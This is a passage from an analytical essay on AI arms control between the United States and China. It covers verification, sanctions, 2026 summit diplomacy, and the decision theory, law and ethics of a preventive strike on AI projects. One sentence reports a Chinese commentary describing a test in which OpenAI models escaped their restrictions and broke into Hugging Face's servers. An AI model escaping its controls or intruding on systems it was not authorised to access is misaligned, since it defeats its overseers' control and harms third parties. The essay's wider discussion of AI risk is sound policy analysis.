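Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in a chapter of Kreps and colleagues, think this conflict between checking and secrecy puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear programmes have distinctive facilities that are mostly separate from the rest of the economy, so inspectors can look at them without seeing much else. AI is used throughout the economy, and military and civilian systems are often functionally identical. The same model, on the same chips, might both schedule hospital appointments and plan air strikes. To check that it was only scheduling appointments, inspectors would need access to both military and commercial secrets.

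Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognise instead of trying to control AI in general. A cartel of leading states and companies would set standards for military systems, such as distinct hardware, verifiable watermarks or particular safety protocols. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, because governments might pay more for compliant systems and help with the cost of compliance, and companies that refused could lose access to valuable markets.

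Labelling military AI systems could reduce the fear of AI weapons, because a government that could tell its rival's military systems from civilian ones would be less likely to mistake a commercial data centre for a military one. But labelling would do much less about recursive self-improvement. A company that automates its own research is doing civilian work, and its unlabelled system might shift the balance of power before any army used it. A government that planned to cheat would also have a strong incentive to leave its most dangerous system unlabelled.

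On 29 September 2026 the White House reached a voluntary safety agreement with firms including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). To reassure China, a cartel would have to include the Chinese government and Chinese companies, and have a way to punish members that broke the rules. Nvidia's participation is relevant because a cartel that controlled the supply of chips could withhold them from violators.

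Brundage also calls for common standards and incentives, but wants AI development to be verified as well. His approach is most plausible for the largest computing clusters, which are expensive, few and hard to hide. The dead-zone argument is strongest against rules about how people use AI, and weaker against a limit on the size of these clusters. A workable agreement might monitor the largest clusters closely and ignore small ones, but it would have to lower the size threshold for monitoring as software improved.

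### Threats behind a treaty

A treaty that governments can break without penalty does little to reassure a nervous rival. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a secret project, that a state spends 5 on a forbidden project and gains 20 if nobody stops it. If the only penalty is losing the project, inspectors must catch it more than 75 per cent of the time to make cheating unprofitable. If the state also loses 15 through sanctions when caught, catching it 43 per cent of the time is enough. A credible threat of sanctions can therefore partly replace intrusive inspection.

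A threat to enforce an agreed rule differs from a unilateral first strike, even if it could end in force. The target has accepted the rule and can avoid punishment by following it. The other parties must produce evidence of a breach, and the rule binds them too, so they cannot destroy a rival's project and then continue the same work themselves. A state that strikes on its own decides what counts as dangerous, judges the evidence itself and may be trying to win the race.

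A missile strike on an American data centre could lead to nuclear war even if a treaty allowed it. China and the United States would therefore need penalties that they could credibly impose on each other, such as cutting off chips, restricting trade or ending their own restraint.

A rule can also give an attacker an excuse if one party can decide alone that another has broken it. When the American and British governments invaded Iraq in 2003, they said they were enforcing United Nations resolutions, although the Security Council had not authorised the invasion and Iraq turned out to have no stocks of banned weapons.

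Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, if a participant reported serious violations, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Patell and Guest cite this "snapback" as a partial precedent for automatic penalties. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025, and the sanctions formally returned that September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. An AI agreement with automatic penalties would face the same difficulty if it depended on other great powers to enforce them.

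### Diplomacy in late 2026

When Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington on 24 September 2026, he said of superintelligence that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Trump's government now calls all AI "super intelligence", so such statements may not refer to AI far beyond human ability. Two days later the two governments announced a regular "super intelligence" dialogue, which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed on a channel for AI incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

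The incident channel may be the most useful of these steps for preventing a war by mistake. In a crisis like the one in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, a government could use it to ask whether the other government was behind a cyberattack before retaliating, although it might not believe the answer.

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). They agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between their countries. Trump also proposed more cooperation on superintelligence, according to Yang and Wang's Chinese-language report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), but he warned that regulation could hold back innovation (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation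 as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

The next day Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said that both presidents wanted a human involved in any decision to launch a major military operation (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's reports mention Xi's general call for human control but not an agreement on military decisions. Xi and President Biden had agreed in 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

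A rule of this kind could prevent an AI system from starting a war by itself. It would not stop a president from ordering a first strike, and it would not limit how fast either country's AI improves. Nobody has announced a way to verify it. By Patell and Guest's standards it is still mostly cheap talk, though regular meetings can help each side see whether the other's aims are changing and prepare for stronger commitments.

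Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. AsiaOne reports Bessent's view that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) also describes the dispute over chips as unresolved. The restrictions may slow a potentially dangerous Chinese project, but they also make it harder for China to believe that the United States would let it keep up.

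Chinese officials are paying more attention to the risks of self-improving AI. On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that people did not intend and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy cited by jacquesthibs, called this the strongest language on the subject in so authoritative an outlet. The Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The article did not call for slowing down, and it may express the journal's view rather than a new policy. Meanwhile, Chinese companies are pursuing self-improvement, and Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

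A Chinese government that took the warning seriously would have more reason to negotiate, but it might also fear American AI more. In a July commentary on the journal's website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, Zhong (2026) discussed a test in which OpenAI models escaped their restrictions and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Zhong blamed America's market-led approach for giving safety too little attention. Inspections of safety practices might reduce that fear, but promises not to conquer China would not.

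On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a broader agreement among governments that people must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Independent checks could help with verification if they covered unreleased models and the automation of research, and if both the United States and China admitted the inspectors. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at this year's G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

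## Comparing a first strike with the alternatives

A government can choose to strike first without expecting the strike to go well, as long as it expects every alternative to go worse. Comparing the options shows how much a government would have to believe before a strike became its least bad option.

### When striking beats waiting

Suppose a government sees a chance a that its rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, and a chance h that the rival would then use it to subjugate other countries. If subjugation would mean a loss of S, the expected loss from waiting is a × h × S. A strike has a chance s of removing this danger for good. It also has a chance e of leading to nuclear war, with a loss of W, and it brings other costs, k, such as lost trade. (These letters have new meanings here. The earlier formula for a preventive attack used a single figure for everything the attacker would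 lose.) Striking beats waiting only if

s·a·h·S > e·W + k.

The left side is the expected harm the strike prevents, and the right side is the expected harm it causes. The table gives the highest risk of nuclear war at which a strike is still worthwhile, if s is 0.5 and k is zero. All the numbers are illustrative because nobody can measure these quantities.

| Values of a and h | Nuclear war as bad as subjugation | Nuclear war three times as bad |
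|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent each | 4.5 per cent | 1.5 per cent |
| 60 per cent each | 18 per cent | 6 per cent |
| 90 per cent each | about 40 per cent | 13.5 per cent |

Two governments could agree about the danger of nuclear war and still reach opposite decisions. If both put the risk at 10 per cent and consider nuclear war no worse than subjugation, a government that puts a and h at 30 per cent each should wait, while one that puts them at 90 per cent each should strike. Because a and h are multiplied together, tripling both raises the limit ninefold. If Fearon is right that nuclear arsenals will stay secure, a is small and the strike is hard to justify.

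Waiting also carries a risk of nuclear war, so e should be how much a strike adds to that risk. If the risk is 5 per cent with waiting and 15 per cent with a strike, e is 10 percentage points.

### What the inequality leaves out

A strike on data centres is more likely to delay the rival than to remove the danger permanently. Delay helps only if the attacker uses it to catch up or reach an agreement. If the strike has a 50 per cent chance of working and the attacker then has a 30 per cent chance of making good use of the delay, s falls from 0.5 to 0.15. Even a government that put both a and h at 90 per cent should then accept no more than a 12 per cent risk of nuclear war, compared with about 40 per cent before.

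A strike can also make the rival more hostile. Suppose a is 60 per cent and h is 30 per cent, so that the chance of subjugation without a strike is 18 per cent. If a strike works half the time but doubles h when it fails, the chance of subjugation is still 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 18 per cent. The strike would then not reduce the danger of subjugation, even if it carried no risk of nuclear war.

Scott Silverstone argues, in Levy's summary, that British leaders had similar worries about Germany in 1936. They rejected force partly because they feared it would not solve their security problem and would leave Europe with an unstable order that many people considered illegitimate.

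Fear of losing control of AI adds to the left side of the inequality, but only if the attacker does not go on to build an equally dangerous system.

The inequality also includes only the attacker's losses, although a nuclear war could kill people in countries that had no part in the dispute. Including those deaths would raise W, perhaps by a lot, so a strike that satisfies the inequality for one country might not satisfy it once everyone's losses are counted. RAND's *The Strategist's Dilemma* uses a distinction from the philosopher Thomas Nagel to explain why it is difficult for national leaders to take foreign deaths into account. Everyone has a reason to prevent suffering, whoever suffers, but leaders also have special duties to their own citizens. Nagel thought that reasoning could not remove the tension between the two.

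### Comparing more than two options

A strike that is better than waiting may still be worse than another policy. The following example sets S at 100, W at 200, a at 60 per cent and h at 50 per cent. The strike has a 50 per cent chance of success, a 5 per cent chance of causing nuclear war and other losses of 2.

| Policy | Assumed effect | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | None | 30 |
| Strike | As described above | 27 |
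| Keep pace in AI | Reduces a to 40 per cent, costs 5 | 25 |
| Resilience | Reduces S to 60, costs 5 | 23 |
| Seek an agreement | 40 per cent chance of removing the danger, costs 3 | 21 |
| Agreement and resilience | Both effects and both costs | 18.8 |

A first strike is better than waiting but worse than all the other alternatives. An agreement would need only a 20 per cent chance of success to do as well as a strike. The peaceful policies can also support one another, whereas a strike would probably end any negotiation.

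Under different assumptions, the strike would again be the best option, for example if the rival refused to negotiate, resilience cost 15 and keeping pace was impossible. A government that wants to justify a strike therefore has to show why each alternative would fail, including accepting decline. Britain let the United States overtake it without a war, and Soviet leaders let their state dissolve in 1991 although they had thousands of nuclear weapons. But neither government expected its rival to gain the power to impose any terms it liked.

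*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), published by the research group AI Futures Project, describes in detail how an agreement might work. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, until 2040. The plan makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up. It also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", which keeps the threat of force but makes it part of an arrangement both sides have accepted. The group is recommending this plan, not predicting it, and calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of".

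### RAND's case for keeping options open

In 2026, RAND proposed "Freedom of Action", a strategy for the United States based on the premise that a government may not know which policy is best until it learns more about AI. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 473* that the strategy aims to preserve the country's ability to secure a geopolitical advantage and to ensure that humanity survives "with agency".

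RAND compares seven possible strategies.

| Strategy | What the United States would do |
|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress other countries' programmes |
| Co-Development | Build safe superintelligence with a consortium that includes China |
| Preparedness | Coordinate informally with others and prepare to recover from AI accidents |
| Moratorium | Seek a verifiable worldwide halt above agreed thresholds |
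| Deterrence | Halt its own most advanced work and prevent foreign programmes, destroying them if necessary |
| Continuity of Society | Build protected settlements so that some people survive if all else fails |
| Acceleration | Rely on markets and competition to make AI safe |

The choice depends on five unknowns: how soon AI will stop being worth the risk, whether people and AI can coexist, whether states can agree on restraint, whether one state can gain a decisive advantage, and whether anyone can suppress a rival's programme. The last two correspond roughly to a and s in the inequality. Of the seven strategies, Deterrence is the closest to a policy of striking first. It also avoids one common objection, because the United States would give up the same kind of work it was prepared to destroy elsewhere.

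RAND recommends that the United States fund things that several of the seven options need, instead of choosing one option now. These include AI safety research, better knowledge of AI systems at home and abroad, technology for verifying agreements, reformed security institutions and emergency plans. Clark's main conclusion is that this would take a lot of money. He thinks current American policy mostly resembles Acceleration, and compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

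The previous table leaves out the value of waiting for more information. If the government waited six months, it might learn for certain whether its rival would gain a decisive advantage. In this example, there is a 40 per cent chance that it would find no danger, in which case it would lose nothing. If the danger were real, it could still strike, but its chance of success would have fallen from 50 to 40 per cent and its loss would be 42. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 0.6 × 42, or about 25, compared with 27 for striking at once. Waiting is the better choice as long as the later strike would have at least a 34 per cent chance of success.

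Recursive self-improvement weakens this argument because the chance of success might collapse within those six months, and the evidence at the end of them might still be unclear. The argument better supports spending on verification and emergency plans, which has to begin early to be useful.

An American policy of keeping every option open may also alarm China, because one of those options is American dominance. To reassure China, the United States would have to give up some freedom of action, which is difficult under a policy meant to preserve that freedom. Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy also aims to preserve decision-makers' long-term options, but it does not try to win the race.

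### The Calvinball objection

In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that debates about AI and war can turn into Calvinball, the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. For example, if one person suggests smuggling weapons past a perfect missile defence, another imagines an AI that detects every smuggler.

Fearon writes that if people may attribute to AI any power the laws of physics allow, there are infinitely many threats and no protection against them. The only rational policy would then be to destroy all AI research everywhere at once, by force if necessary. Racing to get such powers first would make little sense, because no safeguard could make even one's own government trustworthy enough to hold them.

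In the inequality, this means setting *a* close to 100 per cent and making *S* arbitrarily large. The left side then exceeds the right however likely nuclear war is. An argument that leads to the same conclusion whatever the evidence is a poor basis for a decision. The same argument would have justified attacking many earlier lines of research whose limits nobody yet knew.

Fearon therefore suggests asking what even superintelligence could not do. It could not travel faster than light or reliably predict a single event that depends on countless hidden interactions, such as whether the United States and China will be at war in a particular year. It could design a brilliant weapon, but people would still have to make thousands of decisions about how to build and use it, and they would disagree about many of them.

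He accepts that such limits are loose. His objection is therefore strongest against claims that AI will find some unspecified way to dominate everyone. It is weaker against Pimpale's argument about cheaper interceptors and better tracking, which includes costs and dates that others can check. Anyone arguing for a strike should at least specify which capability the rival would gain, how it would defeat nuclear retaliation and why the attacker could not counter it.

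### Small chances of enormous losses

Someone might think domination through AI is very unlikely and still favour a strike because the domination could be permanent. Suppose the chance of domination is one in a thousand, and a strike has a 50 per cent chance of eliminating that risk but a 5 per cent chance of causing a nuclear war. The strike then reduces expected harm if permanent domination would be more than 100 times as bad as the war. Someone who counts the harm to every future generation might believe it would be that bad.

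But a strike could also make permanent domination more likely. If it failed and drove the rival into a secret, hurried programme, the chance of domination might rise from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent. Averaged over success and failure, the chance after a strike would then be 0.15 per cent, which is higher than if the government had waited. If a failed strike raised the chance only to 0.15 per cent, the average would be lower than if the government had waited. The case for war would therefore depend on a difference of a fraction of a percentage point, which no intelligence service could detect.

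Ignoring every small chance would also be a mistake. Governments sensibly prepare for rare floods and epidemics, but those preparations do not carry a serious risk of another catastrophe, and neither do most measures to make a country more resilient against AI. Brian Jackson of RAND argues that resilience becomes more important as the risks from AI grow more severe and spread more easily, until a country's survival may depend on it. *The Strategist's Dilemma* holds that catastrophic and irreversible risks should limit which strategies a government may consider at all, rather than only being weighed against the benefits. A strike that could start a nuclear war is an obvious candidate for exclusion.

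### Article 51 and the *Caroline*

The United Nations Charter generally allows a state to use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, agree with most authorities that a preventive attack is illegal unless the Council authorises it.

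The UN Security Council could not authorise a strike on American or Chinese AI projects if the target country objected, since both countries have a veto. Buchanan and Keohane cite the political scientist Inis Claude, who compared the veto to "a fuse in an electrical circuit". Claude thought it safer for the Council to be unable to act when the great powers were in sharp conflict.

Many lawyers accept that a state may use force just before an armed attack reaches it. *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter of an Oxford handbook, defines *anticipatory self-defence* as force that halts an imminent armed attack. The usual test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American ship that British forces destroyed near Niagara Falls in 1837. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means,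 and no moment of deliberation". The force must also be limited to what that need requires.

Lawyers disagree about how much weight to put on imminence. Oakley (2020) argues that the main question is whether force is necessary, and that imminence is only one factor. The Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* reads Webster's letter in the same way. On this view, a threat months away might justify force if nothing else could stop it, but the attacker would have to show that negotiation, protection and sanctions would not work.

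A company that automates its research does not meet the stricter test. Buchanan and Keohane note that the term "imminent attack" usually covers cases in which a state has mobilised its forces with apparently aggressive intent. Faster AI research is not a mobilisation, and a missile strike to stop it would itself be an armed attack, giving the victim a right of self-defence.

McMahan's *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* gives two reasons why it may once have seemed reasonable to make states wait rather than strike first. War is usually disastrous for everyone, and a state could often still defend itself after its enemy had attacked. The second reason would no longer hold if AI made the first strike decisive. But China and the United States have secure second-strike forces and can still retaliate, so that reason holds for them until their ability to retaliate is in real danger.

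### Whether a preventive war could be just

The law might forbid an attack that was morally right. In *Preventive War* (2004), David Luban asks which rule about preventive war would have the best results if most states followed it most of the time. He rejects a general permission to attack whenever fighting now seems better than fighting later. Such a rule would have allowed either superpower to strike first in the Cold War if it saw a military opportunity, and would allow India and Pakistan to attack each other.

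Luban also argues that the rule would apply where human judgement is at its worst. Reasonable people disagree about distant threats, leaders seldom think clearly when the stakes are very high, and once a preventive war has begun nobody can learn whether the threat was real. Walzer had similarly argued that nobody could run the experiments needed to learn whether such wars save lives. Governments can also deliberately exaggerate a threat. Luban mentions the 2003 invasion of Iraq but considers dishonesty a lesser objection, because the others apply even to a government acting in good faith.

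Permitting preventive attacks would itself create threats. If each of two rivals may attack the other on the basis of its own private calculations, each has a new reason to fear the other and so a new reason to attack. Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, thinks that Luban underrates this danger. When nearly all states accept that nobody may strike first, waiting is usually safer, and each state knows that the same is true for its rival. States lose this reassurance once preventive attacks are permitted.

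Shue makes an exception for terrorists who will try to kill people regardless of what anyone else does, since no rule will change their behaviour. China and the United States, by contrast, each adjust their policies to what they expect from the other, so a doctrine of preventive strikes on AI projects would probably make both more dangerous.

Luban would permit a preventive war only against what he calls a rogue state, and only by the country it threatens. Such a state has a militaristic outlook, an ideology that approves of violence and a history of acting on it, and is building up the means to threaten others. Hitler's Germany is his clearest case. In *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum*, Posner and Sykes (2004) also use a model of states' decisions to argue that it may be proper to widen the right of self-defence against rogue states under certain conditions.

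This exception fits AI badly. A Chinese official could cite American attacks on Iraq and Iran as a history of violence, and an American official could cite China's threats against Taiwan, but neither record would show that a company's research was part of a plan for conquest. Luban also excludes threats to a country's prosperity, because including them would have justified Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. Fear of falling far behind a rival's AI-driven economy is therefore not a sufficient reason to strike first.

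Luban's rule would also not allow a country to attack an AI project only because its developers might lose control of it. The rule covers only dangers that the target intends, since otherwise a country that released large amounts of greenhouse gases could become a lawful target. Someone who thinks uncontrolled AI could kill everyone may reply that the scale of the harm matters more than anyone's intentions. But accepting that reply brings back the problem of acting on small chances of enormous losses. It would also let each side attack the other, since neither knows how to make superintelligence safe.

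### Making the attacker answer for its decision

Buchanan and Keohane think that a blanket ban on preventive force also carries risks. They note that Britain and France had better evidence against Germany in 1939 than in 1936, but by then Germany was harder to stop. They propose letting a state attack preventively if it first accepts a set of obligations.

A state seeking to strike first would make a binding agreement with a diverse group of countries and present its evidence to the Security Council. After the attack, an impartial body would judge whether the evidence had been accurate and the force proportionate. An attacker that had misled the Council would face penalties, and so would states that had blocked a justified attack. A powerful country could place assets in escrow beforehand to ensure that it paid any penalty. If the Council refused permission, the state could take its case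 to a coalition of democracies with similar procedures.

A requirement to publish evidence and pay for mistakes might have discouraged some past attacks, but it would be less effective at preventing an attack on an AI project. The attacker might have to reveal how it had penetrated the rival's networks, and the rival could move its models or put its forces on alert while the Council deliberated. China would be unlikely to accept a coalition of democracies as an impartial judge. After a nuclear war, there might be no functioning body to hold the review, and no payment could make up for the harm.

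The first half of the proposal, which would make a state show its evidence in public, could still be useful. The rival might respond by opening a site to inspectors or explaining what it was doing. If the alarm was false, both states would then have a chance to find out before either attacked.

### Imminence when danger grows in months

Luban suggests measuring imminence by the probability of an attack rather than by how soon it will come. An attack that is 80 per cent likely might count as imminent even if it is some way off. He warns against reaching that figure by adding up small risks over time. With a 10 per cent chance of an attack each year, the cumulative chance reaches about 80 per cent after 15 years. But a rival that is only 10 per cent likely to attack in any year probably has no intention of attacking.

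With recursive self-improvement, the same calculation might run over months. If a decisive breakthrough had a 10 per cent chance of happening each month, the chance that the rival had gained the capability would pass 80 per cent after a little over 15 months. Faster research would bring that point closer, but it would not make the rival more likely to abuse the capability once it had it. If that likelihood were 30 per cent, the overall chance of abuse would be only about 24 per cent.

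A lagging state could answer that its last chance to act may come long before any attack, because the leader will soon be able to block a strike. If "imminent" meant "about to become unstoppable", a strike before that point might qualify as a response to an imminent threat. But the attacker's closing opportunity is not evidence of what the rival intends. The leader could use the same argument, since its own chance to preserve a monopoly would also be closing.

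The necessity test is a better guide. Speed might excuse a state from waiting for missiles to launch, but the state would still need evidence that its rival was preparing to use force, and good reason to think that a strike would end the danger. Orders to prepare a disarming attack would be evidence of such preparation, while a steep rise in benchmark scores would not.

The state would also have to show that it had no alternative, but several months are enough to move launchers out of their garrisons, send submarines to sea and demand an inspection. A government that had neglected these measures, or refused to negotiate while there was time, could hardly claim that its rival had left it no choice.
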